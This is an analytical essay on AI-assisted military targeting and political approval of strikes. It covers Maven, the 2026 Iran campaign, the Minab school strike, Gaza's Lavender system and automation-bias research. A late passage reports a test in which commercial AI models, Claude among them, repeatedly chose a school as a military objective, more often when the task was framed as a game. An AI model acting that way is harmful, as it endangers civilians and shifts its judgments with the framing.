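In June 2025 a US Air Force training squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada tested an AI tool that gave real-time recommendations to teams handling dynamic targets. The tool was meant to reduce the strain on the teams and speed up parts of the sequence from finding a target to assessing the strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. The article gives no times, error rates or scores against unaided planners. A useful trial would give the same problems to teams with and without the tool, and have experienced officers mark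 the plans for speed and for mistakes, which could cancel out any time saved.

The same article describes software for one part of the collateral damage estimate. Palantir's tool searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and anything else in the databases that the commander has chosen. The commander also sets the search radius and the number of checks, but the tool always checks the no-strike list. That list can be out of date, as it was for the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, so Palantir suggests adding phone-location data, social media and aid workers' reports, which come too fast for people to read in time.

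This could make estimates better as well as faster. In 1999, a second source showing a new embassy on the site would have helped more than speed. But the tool only finds what someone has recorded, and the hard part of the estimate, how many people will be inside at that hour, still depends largely on the data and the analyst. Palantir has an interest in presenting the tool well, and the article contains no measurement of how often it finds civilians whom analysts would have missed. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that works to reduce civilian casualties, told the magazine that AI could help, but she also saw a tension between its speed and the need to study who is living around a target.

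### Twenty people and a thousand decisions

Probasco's study is the source of two staffing figures often cited in writing about Maven. She reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the 2003 Iraq invasion's cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff.

Twenty people did as much as 2,000, which is an impressive saving of labor, but they did not do it a hundred times faster. They were working in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets, with no enemy trying to hide or jam their systems. Probasco interviewed participants without naming them and watched one exercise. She does not define "performance" or say how many of the 2,000 worked in the Iraq cell itself and how many supported it from elsewhere. The finding is good evidence that software can replace a lot of clerical work, but weaker evidence that twenty people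 could do the same job in a war.

Probasco wrote that army leaders "hope" firing units will one day make a thousand good decisions in an hour, including decisions to reject targets. One person deciding at that rate would have 3.6 seconds for each target. Some accounts treat the figure as Maven's current output, and the headline of Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* makes the goal sound a little more like an existing capability.

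Wikipedia's *Project Maven* cites a more modest estimate from a senior targeting officer, who thought he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, a gain of less than threefold. The estimate is his impression of his own work, but it compares the same task with and without the software.

### How approval became faster

Maven sends a request up the chain of command electronically and shows each officer the same information. How long the request waits depends on who has to approve it and what they need to know first. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, said planners had told him that in 2015 a target in Syria could take more than 45 days to approve, because the rules for some targets required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. He also said that early in the Afghan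 war, the four-star general who led Central Command had to approve every bomb.

Deptula is a professional advocate for air power who dislikes such rules, and the 45-day delay was surely one of the bad cases. But he blamed it on policy, not a shortage of data, and later events fit that explanation. In February 2025 the Trump administration lowered the level of approval that many airstrikes needed, as Lamothe reported in the Washington Post. A few weeks later American forces were bombing the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen allied with Iran. Alex Grynkewich, then the Joint Staff's director for operations, said the looser restrictions had allowed a faster tempo, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US*.

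A minister can get approvals within hours, without buying software, by letting colonels approve targets that used to need a general's approval.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 in an operation it named Epic Fury. Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Department of War transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Central Command (CENTCOM) published later totals in three 2026 fact sheets: *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, the last dated 6 April. The daily pace in each period is the number of new targets divided by the number of days.

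| Up to | Targets struck in total | New targets a day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first 24 hours | more than 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 12 March | about 6,000 | about 420 |
| 28 March | more than 11,000 | about 310 |
| 6 April | more than 13,000 | about 220 |

All of these counts come from the side that did the bombing, and none comes with a definition of "target", which could mean a missile factory, a single launcher or one of seven ships at a pier. The counts are reliable enough to show the scale of the campaign and the direction of its pace, which fell by more than three-quarters in under six weeks.

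The first-day total is poor evidence of how fast AI can propose targets. Caine called the attack the culmination of months, "and in some cases, years", of planning against that set of targets. He also described hundreds of fighters, dozens of tankers and two aircraft carriers moving into place over the previous 30 days. CSIS calls the total ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. The Gulf War coalition kept up its thousand strike sorties a day without anything like Maven. Sorties and targets are different measures, but the number of aircraft clearly matters as much as the software.

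Stanley's figure looks more specific, and it carries more weight than a podium remark because he gave it under oath. In the declaration, which Schogol quotes, he said that the military used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. But Caine had cited tens of thousands of pieces of ordnance in the first two days alone, so Stanley was probably counting only the strikes that Maven had helped to plan, or the two men meant different things by a munition. By October 2026, Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that officials "used Maven to identify and bomb" those 2,000 targets. Saying that they used Maven to identify the targets goes further than the declaration, because planners had identified many of them long before the war.

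Later counts are more useful for judging target nomination. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, Central Command's commander, said US forces had struck more than 5,500 targets. The same day Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target", but US forces struck at least 7,000 more in the next four weeks. Either Trump was exaggerating or staffs kept finding new targets, and Caine's figures suggest they found many. On 8 April Caine said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets, according to Free Press Journal's *US hits over 13,000 targets, 13 American troops killed in Iran war*.

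That makes about a hundred dynamic targets a day. Michael Kurilla, the general who commanded Central Command before Cooper, told an audience at Vanderbilt University that he had built a system able to "dynamically prosecute" more than a thousand every 24 hours. That was his own account of the system's capacity, and the campaign used perhaps a tenth of it, on average, for targets of this kind.

Cooper made the boldest claim about speed. In the video he released on 11 March, he said that AI could finish in seconds some work that once took hours "and sometimes even days". He named no process and, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted, no system. In the full video, which CENTCOM made to report progress in the war, he makes the claim just after talking about sifting data, and he also says that humans will always decide what to shoot and when.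 So the claim is credible for searching and sorting, and he did not make it about approval. The head of Air Force special operations made a narrower claim that is easier to believe. According to HeliOps' *AFSOC chief says AI tool a success during Epic Fury*, he said that analysts of drone video could now share their findings across the intelligence agencies in seconds instead of hours.

### Who approved the targets

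Trump approved the operation as a whole. His order reached Central Command through Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February, less than ten hours before the attack, and ended "No aborts. Good luck." On 5 March Hegseth said that Central Command's authorities, "through the President and myself", were "maxed out" (Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper*, 2026). When a reporter asked about a nuclear site that seemed untouched, he said that Cooper had a plan and that forces would strike targets or leave them depending on its aims. Hegseth had just spent nearly two hours going through the operation with Cooper, so political oversight had not stopped. But he did not say which targets, if any, still needed Washington's approval, or what civilian toll would require approval at a higher level. In Kosovo the public eventually learned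 which categories of target were reserved for political approval and which leaders could veto them.

A few decisions clearly belonged to the president, including one about a person. The United States and Israel brought the attack forward after learning that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be meeting his top officials that morning, according to *Two weeks of war*, a CNN investigation by Cancryn, Atwood and colleagues. Reuters' *Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei* traced the president's approval to a case that the Israeli prime minister had made to him. Trump very likely considered that target himself.

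Trump also set a political limit on a single raid, ruling out one kind of target and leaving the choice of the rest to others. When American forces struck 90 targets on Kharg Island, the center of Iran's oil exports, they left the oil installations alone. Trump said he had chosen to spare them "for reasons of decency" and would reconsider if Iran interfered with shipping, according to Straight Arrow News' *Trump says US ‘obliterated’ military targets on Kharg Island*.

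For months, Trump weighed whether to strike Iran's power plants and bridges. Hegseth advised him that roads were lawful targets because Iran's army could move missiles on them, and a White House official argued that destroying power plants could cause unrest, according to The Standard's *Trump aides argue Iranian infrastructure is fair game WSJ reports*. The second argument is much weaker because the law requires a target to contribute to military action, and unrest is a political effect. In July, Axios' *Trump held Situation Room meeting on massive new Iran strikes* (2026) described a meeting on strategic targets and a television interview in which he promised to strike power plants and bridges the following week. At the end of the month he was still considering energy targets, according to Axios' *Trump considering strikes on Iranian energy targets within days* (2026).

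Allies could also still say no. After a reporter asked about Britain's refusal to let American forces use Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean, Hegseth complained that Britain had not given them access from the first day. Britain later relented. It still had a veto, as it did when Blair could block bombers flying from British soil, but this one seems to have covered the use of a base and not a list of targets.

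### The plan for AI agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced new AI tools for targeting and battle management. According to Bloomberg, Stanley described them as "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders better information faster and keep human judgment at the center of every targeting decision. An agent is a program that takes a series of steps toward a goal without a person prompting each one. Today an analyst might ask Maven which crossings the enemy used last night, then ask what could hit them. An agent could monitor the crossings, notice the change and propose both a target and a weapon to hit it. The revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026 also describes a future shift to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

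CSIS describes a Maven feature for building assistants and a Palantir demonstration in which an agent took in drone detections and recommended next steps. One agent tool is meant to speed up the start of the cycle, according to the headline of Tucker (2026), *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. Stanley's promise about human judgment doesn't specify a number of targets per person or a minimum time.

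### Three different speeds

AI has mainly increased how fast a staff can propose targets. Leaders control how fast those targets are approved, through the number of people they authorize and the checks they require. How fast an engagement must happen depends mostly on the target. A bunker will still be there next week, but a mobile launcher may drive away within the hour, and air defenders have minutes at most to stop a ballistic missile. People arguing about whether war now moves too fast for political approval tend to mix up these three speeds.

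The Iran campaign had all three kinds of engagement. American and allied batteries shot down hundreds of missiles, and nobody would want a president consulted about each one. Some of the 4,000 dynamic targets allowed very little time for a decision, and slow approval can mean missing the chance to strike. Deptula says that restrictive rules once made American forces pass up a chance to kill Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader. When a target allows so little time, political leaders can only give their guidance beforehand.

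That leaves about 9,000 others, more than two-thirds of the total, and many of them could wait. B-2 bombers flew 37-hour round trips from the United States to hit underground sites, so a president could have read a page on each site during the outbound flight. Leaders had months to review targets for the opening attack. The bombs had to fall together to achieve surprise, but leaders could have approved the targets one at a time beforehand. The number of targets was the obstacle to reviewing each one, and a government that wanted its leaders to look at the fifty most dangerous before the war had ample time.

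## Does approving each target still mean judging it when there are hundreds a day?

A leader has little time to review targets once a war has started. A president who reviewed targets for two hours a day and spent five minutes on each could judge 24 a day. Five minutes is enough to read a page, look at a photograph and ask a question. These numbers are an illustration, and a generous one, since few heads of government have two free hours a day in wartime and the allies needed weeks to agree on one power grid in 1999. The table applies these numbers to the pace of the bombing in Kosovo and Iran.

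| Targets in a day | Hours needed at five minutes each | Seconds for each in a two-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (NATO's opening list, 1999) | 4 | 144 |
| 220 (Iran, early April 2026) | 18 | 33 |
| 420 (Iran, up to 12 March 2026) | 35 | 17 |
| 1,000 (Iran, first day) | 83 | 7 |

At 20 seconds each, the 1,000 targets would take 5.6 hours, so a determined leader could approve all of them in a working day. The two-hour session allows about seven seconds for each target, barely enough to read its name and location.

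A government could divide the list among 42 officials with two hours each, giving every target five minutes. But those officials would be deciding for the president without asking him, so they would also be exercising delegated authority. Having the president read a sample doesn't help much either unless someone chooses it well. If ten of the 1,000 targets rest on a mistake and he reads 24 at random, he has about one chance in five of seeing any of the ten, and he would still have to notice the mistake.

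### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The 20-second figure comes from *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a program that scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, the program marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

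One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and checking dozens a day, with "zero added value as a human". According to the officers, the check mainly confirmed that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women and a woman's name meant the program had made a mistake. The army had earlier examined a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 percent belonged to the groups. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly. The officers said those wrongly listed included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. Most of them would be men, whom the check would have let through.

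In a statement that the Guardian published, the Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that army directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

The army's reply and the officers' account may be more compatible than they seem, because a database can hold scores and a directive that requires an independent examination doesn't set how long it must last. The officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the army's logs, but the account is specific, and several officers described their own conduct unflatteringly. It covers the first weeks of one war and shouldn't be taken to represent all Israeli targeting.

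Officers, not ministers, made the 20-second checks. Their superiors had already set how many civilian deaths were allowed per strike, and the officers were not going to reconsider that limit in 20 seconds. Thirty-seven thousand such checks add up to about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for one person. Spending ten minutes on each name would have taken 30 times as much labor, which is a lot of analysts but not an impossible number for a country at war.

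### Why people go along with the machine

More time would not necessarily have made officers more independent. People often accept a computer's advice even when their own evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied a task similar to target approval in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They showed participants a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then showed one picture again without its mark and asked which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they changed it 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in another. The participants were volunteers with no military duty to perform, and they had less evidence and training than a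 targeting officer. They were partly guessing from a picture they had glimpsed for a moment, so they had good reason to want help.

Experience with AI does seem to affect how much people rely on it, though the relationship isn't linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the excess levelled off among people who knew more. Staff who have just finished a short course on a new program may therefore be the most likely to rely on it too much.

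Doctors are a better comparison than the general public because judging images and cases is their job. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

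A more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in how to use AI. Half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for the rest. The sample is small, but it is discouraging that the training didn't prevent the drop.

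The effort required to reject a suggestion also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Officers in a targeting cell would have the same incentive to approve if approving took a click and rejecting took a written explanation.

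None of these experiments reproduces a headquarters, where several people review each target. They mostly tested one person judging one suggestion. Having several reviewers should help, unless each assumes that another has checked. The researchers also planted errors much more often than a useful program would make them, which may overstate the harm. But rare errors could be harder to catch, because an officer who has seen 200 sound nominations has little reason to examine the next one closely.

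Deferring to the program can also be the right thing to do. If a program is right nine times in ten and a hurried officer seven times in ten, the officer will do better by agreeing every time, but then the approval only provides someone to blame. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing came six and a half months after an American missile attack on a school.

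### The school in Minab

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Saturday is a school day there. The school building stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force.

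The school had once been inside the base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, described in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), dated the wall separating them to between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reported that the school had separate walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings.

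Guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in the neighboring base, according to Amnesty International UK. That makes a stray missile unlikely. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that a fact-finding mission of independent experts, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 to investigate Iran, also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact.

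Nobody has published a final count of the dead. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) gives the mission's figures as more than 150 dead and about 120 children. The usual Iranian figure is 168. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a summary of Iranian state television by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that total includes 123 children aged 7 to 12. Some early Iranian claims were as high as 180.

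All of these numbers depend heavily on Iranian officials, who had an interest in a high one. In the first weeks, Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, said in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that no independent source had confirmed them and that the graves in satellite photographs didn't match. American officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation have since spoken to reporters, and the published figures have settled between 150 and 170. The missiles killed a school full of children, and the uncertainty is now over perhaps twenty of the deaths.

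### What went wrong

According to Middle East Eye, the New York Times found that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still classified the school as part of the Guard's base. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged them, but in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting.

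The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to the Los Angeles Times blamed an accumulation of small failures. The administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which shortened the time for finalizing targets. Staff entered the site in Maven with its old classification, along with other candidates, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staffs had spent hours preparing such lists, including working out how each target served the operation's aims. Much of that work now took several minutes.

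Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The teams map who lives and works around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Their review wasn't compulsory, but it had become routine. None of them reviewed Minab, partly because so few were left and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve them. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

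The UN mission gave a different account of the intelligence. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it adequately. This may be a second failure in addition to the old classification, since a commander's supposed presence would make a supposed naval building a more attractive target, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The Pentagon could settle the matter by publishing its report.

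Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike on the Iranian school, officials said, and an initial military inquiry concluded that it probably was. In March Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. The investigation was nearly complete for months, but in October his advisers were telling colleagues not to expect the report before the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July said he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

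In September the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It judged that the United States knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and acted recklessly, which is a graver finding than negligence. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the report is not binding. The White House and State Department dismissed it and denounced the Human Rights Council, but their published replies did not address the evidence about the school. By November Iran had begun legal action in the United States and four European countries.

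### Was it the AI?

According to the public record, people, not AI, made the original error. They had entered the wrong classification in the database years before the war began and left it there. If the officials' account is right, software contributed by making the list quicker to produce and by giving some staff a false sense that something was checking their work.

Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises.

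The mistake at Central Command differs from the one that most of the experiments study, in which someone, such as a radiologist, accepts a wrong suggestion. The officers apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the site was sound. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found the same problem in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). People monitoring instruments with a mostly reliable automated aid missed more of the events that the aid failed to point out than people with no aid did.

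The Los Angeles Times does not say whether an algorithm ranked the school among the first-day targets or a person did so with Maven's help. Staff reportedly used Claude to flag potential targets during the war, but no one has established that a language model handled this target.

A later experiment tested whether current models could have recognized the school. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gave them satellite images of the Minab area from 2024 and 2025, long after the wall went up, and asked them to pick out military objectives. Each model had 32 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose the school 22 times and OpenAI's models never did, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. When the researchers described the exercise as a game, Claude chose the school 23 times, and three OpenAI models chose it 9, 11 and 13 times.

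The test is not direct evidence about the February strike. Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 only in September 2026, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* notes that the simulations didn't establish that any of the models had played a part in the strike. Vals tested commercial models, not the versions built for government, and left out lawyers, other intelligence and human review. Anthropic said that the test measured image recognition, not competence in real operations, and that such uses broke its rules.

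It does bear on the tempting remedy of having a second program look at fresh pictures. Even with the wall in view, the answer varied with the model and with whether the prompt mentioned a game. Asking a model to find military objectives next to a real naval base probably also made it more likely to find them. A better check would ask for evidence that a building is *not* military. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that look for factors that would disqualify a target. One unnamed person familiar with the work says they have already caught some anomalies, but that is thin evidence that they work well.

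### The embassy and the school

Slower approval would not necessarily have saved the school. In 1999, lawyers, a coordination board and senior officers all approved the target that turned out to be the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, in a war that produced far fewer targets a day. CIA officers had mistaken the embassy for a nearby arms agency, while the school stood on land that had once been part of a base. But in both cases the military's records about the site were out of date, and every later check relied on them. Somebody junior had also noticed something in each case, but the doubt never reached the people deciding. A CIA analyst's questions about the embassy target went unresolved, and the 2019 remark about Minab was in an unconnected system.

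Slowness therefore isn't enough, but speed still makes such errors do more damage, because a mistake in an old record is harmless until someone acts on it. Suppose one target folder in a thousand describes a building whose use has since changed. NATO's opening list of 50 would probably have contained none of these, while a campaign of 13,000 targets would contain about 13. The number of wrong buildings grows with the number of targets unless the records also improve.

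An officer with several minutes for a whole list also has little chance to pass on a doubt. The investigators evidently thought the time pressure mattered, but it is harder to say how much, since the classification had gone uncorrected for almost a decade when nobody was in a hurry. General Caine said the opening attack took months and sometimes years of planning, and someone could have checked the school at any point in those years.

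The check would also have taken little time. Commercial satellite images showed the soccer pitch. Assuming a trained analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target's description with a recent picture, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours. Central Command's old civilian-harm team of ten could have done that in two or three days, and the one person who remained would have needed about a month. Some sites would take much longer than ten minutes, but the work is easy to divide, and analysts can do most of it before a war begins.

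### Facts and wisdom

Approving a target combines two tasks that call for different people. Someone has to check whether the building is what the target folder says, who is likely to be inside, and how old the evidence is. Someone else has to judge whether the attack is politically wise if the facts are right. A bridge near a neutral frontier could pass every factual check and still be politically unwise to bomb.

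A political leader can't do much to check the facts about a target. If Trump had read a page on Minab, it would presumably have described a Revolutionary Guard naval facility near the Strait of Hormuz, with the coordinates and an estimate of the harm. He had already decided to attack Iran, and the Guard's navy was an obvious target. After five minutes' careful thought, he would very likely have approved the strike. That would have been a reasonable judgment based on the page, but the building it described no longer existed. General Kelche was in that position in 1999, when he raised no objection to bombing an arms store. Giving a leader an hour instead of five minutes would not help much, because everything on the page comes from the same record.

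Leaders can sometimes add a relevant fact from their own knowledge, though they can't verify the facts they receive. In 1999 the French saw that the Socialist Party headquarters in Belgrade also housed television studios, which neither casualty estimate mentioned. They noticed because the studios' location was public and governments worry about the deaths of journalists. A foreign minister may likewise know that a delegation is staying in a certain hotel.

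Political leaders can judge whether a strike is wise, and in a democracy they have the best claim to do so because they answer to voters for the result. This doesn't always take long. If the first line of a target's folder says that a bridge lies near a neutral country's border, a leader may need only 20 seconds to see the problem. But someone must first write that line and choose the folder as one of the few that reach the leader.

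For most targets there is little to decide individually. The decision to attack the Guard's naval forces covered many of the thousand targets on the first day in Iran, and a leader who approved each pier and barracks separately would have been making the same decision repeatedly. Reviewing targets one at a time could even hide how the whole list would affect the chances of ending the war, since each target might look sensible on its own.

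Political leaders affected whether the military had its facts right about Minab long before anyone put the school on a target list. Hegseth decided how many people would work on civilian harm, and the administration decided how large the opening attack had to be and how soon it had to happen. Either decision had more effect on whether somebody would look at a recent picture of the school than a president's approval of the target could have had. A leader who wants the facts to be right can take a few seconds to ask how old the evidence is for a thousand targets at once, and can insist that someone other than the person who nominated each target has checked it.

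## Can leaders approve kinds of targets instead of single ones?

Leaders can also make the political judgment about a thousand targets in a single order. NATO's Council gave Clark such an order in 1999, and Short wanted a broader one. A preapproved target class is a more precise permission that defines targets by type, place, time and expected harm. Once leaders approve the class, officers decide whether each nominated target fits it, and a commander may attack any that do without further political approval.

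### Writing the class

"Bridges" would be too broad a class, since it covers both a bridge that supplies an army and a footbridge in a park. The table shows a better class for the imaginary bridge near a neutral frontier. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Element | What the order might require |
|---|---|
| Type of object | Road bridges that carried military supplies in the past week |
| Area | The southern provinces, at least 20 kilometres from the neutral frontier |
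| Hours | Ten at night to three in the morning |
| Expected harm | No more than five civilian deaths in any strike |
| Certainty | Two independent sources on the military traffic and an image less than three days old |
| Who approves | The air commander |
| Expiry | After 14 days, or as soon as peace talks begin |

Most of these lines replace a judgment that leaders would otherwise make bridge by bridge. The distance from the frontier deals with escalation, the hours deal with the Saturday market, and the ceiling on deaths is the government's own limit. The class expires because a bridge worth destroying in the first week may be worth keeping once peacekeepers are preparing to cross it. The line on certainty contains no political judgment, but a similar line might have saved the school in Minab, where a recent image would have shown a soccer pitch.

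Officers then check each nomination in a fixed order. They start with the no-strike list, which overrides everything else. Next they check whether the strike falls into a reserved category, such as strikes that might kill foreign diplomats. If it does, they send it to political leaders, even if the target fits an approved class. Otherwise, they compare the target with the approved classes and send it up the chain of command if it fits none of them.

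Under Short's scheme, by contrast, commanders could attack anything in his broad sets of targets unless a leader had listed it as an exception. Leaders who write exceptions must think of every bridge they would want to spare, while those who write narrow permissions only have to know what they want attacked. If they forget to permit something, the usual result is a delay. Delay does more harm when the target is a mobile launcher, so a government could sensibly approve broad classes of launchers and narrow classes of bridges.

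Software suits much of this work. It can measure the distance to the frontier, read the date of an image and block a strike outside the permitted hours more reliably than a tired officer can. But deciding whether the trucks on the bridge are military still requires weighing evidence.

### Thirty civilians in Iraq

The simplest way to divide authority is by the number of civilians a strike is likely to kill. During the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, air commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any planned strike likely to kill more than 30. In *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002*, Gordon (2003) reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them, citing an internal briefing by General Michael Moseley, who had run the air war. The threshold may have been 30 rather than 31. Marc Garlasco, who recommended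 targets for the Pentagon, remembered that 29 expected deaths were "not a problem" and that 30 meant going to Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush, according to Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*.

Allied aircraft made about 20,000 strikes in that war, so the rule sent roughly one in 400 to Rumsfeld. This limited the demands on his time, but it is less clear whether the rule did anything else, since he apparently refused none of them. The journalist Andrew Cockburn, quoted in Business Insider, called the approval "pretty much pro forma".

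The rule may have been useful even though the approval rate was 100 percent. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch, which investigated the air war later in 2003, that staff had started with more than 11,000 aim points. Before any targets reached Washington, staff threw out many and changed the plans for many others to reduce the harm. That left 24 to 28 especially dangerous targets, all connected to the command of Iraq's forces. Officers briefed Bush on these, and aircraft eventually hit 20 of them. A planner who knows that a 2,000-pound bomb would need the defense secretary's approval has a good reason to check whether a smaller one would work.

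The same incentive could lead staffs to lower an estimate from 32 to 29. Nobody has published the estimates, so we can't tell whether suspiciously many fell just below the threshold. The official's 28 targets don't match Moseley's count of more than 50 proposals. Moseley may have included strikes proposed after the war began, but that is a guess.

The rule did not prevent the strikes on Iraqi leaders, which Human Rights Watch thought had probably killed the most civilians. American aircraft tried 50 times to kill Iraqi leaders during the invasion and never succeeded. Staff often located them by their satellite phones, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 metres. On 7 April, 45 minutes after a report that Saddam Hussein had entered a building in Baghdad, a bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs there. They killed about 18 civilians but not Hussein, who lived for another three and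 a half years.

Human Rights Watch examined four of the 50 strikes and found that they had killed 1, 17, 6 and 18 civilians. Each figure is below 30, so even a perfect forecast of the harm would not have sent any of the four to Rumsfeld. General Stanley McChrystal, who briefed reporters for the Joint Staff, said that fleeting targets "all fit into pre-thought out criteria", and these targets did. A government that has invaded a country to remove its ruler will naturally approve attacks on him. But the method of finding members of the approved class failed in all 50 strikes, and the permission stayed in force throughout.

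### Twenty civilians in Gaza

Israel's military leadership set a similar numerical limit on 7 October 2023, a few hours after Hamas attacked. According to a New York Times investigation published in December 2024, the order let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike and widened the range of military targets to include ordinary fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could often approve a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths. The limit was sometimes five and rarely ten or more. The intelligence officers who described the Lavender program to Yuval Abraham gave a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant. The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed and said it had followed the law. In November 2023, it halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger to kill a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat.

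A limit on civilian deaths per strike hardly limits a campaign when the class of targets is very large. The Israeli limit of 20 was lower than the American limit of 30, but Israeli officers applied theirs to a list of as many as 37,000 people, while only about 50 strikes exceeded the American limit in the war it was attached to. Multiplying 20 by 37,000 gives 740,000 permitted civilian deaths, about a third of Gaza's population. Nobody intended or came near that total, and many strikes endangered far fewer than 20 people. But the size of the class matters as much as the limit per strike, and a minister shown only the limit would not have known how many people it applied to.

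### Four sets of American rules

The most detailed public examples of classes of targets come from American rules on killing terrorism suspects outside war zones. Under the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), President Barack Obama approved a plan for each operation or campaign. The plan had to state its objectives, how long the authority would last, the legal basis and the aircraft involved. Before a strike, officers needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would die, and had to conclude that capture wasn't feasible.

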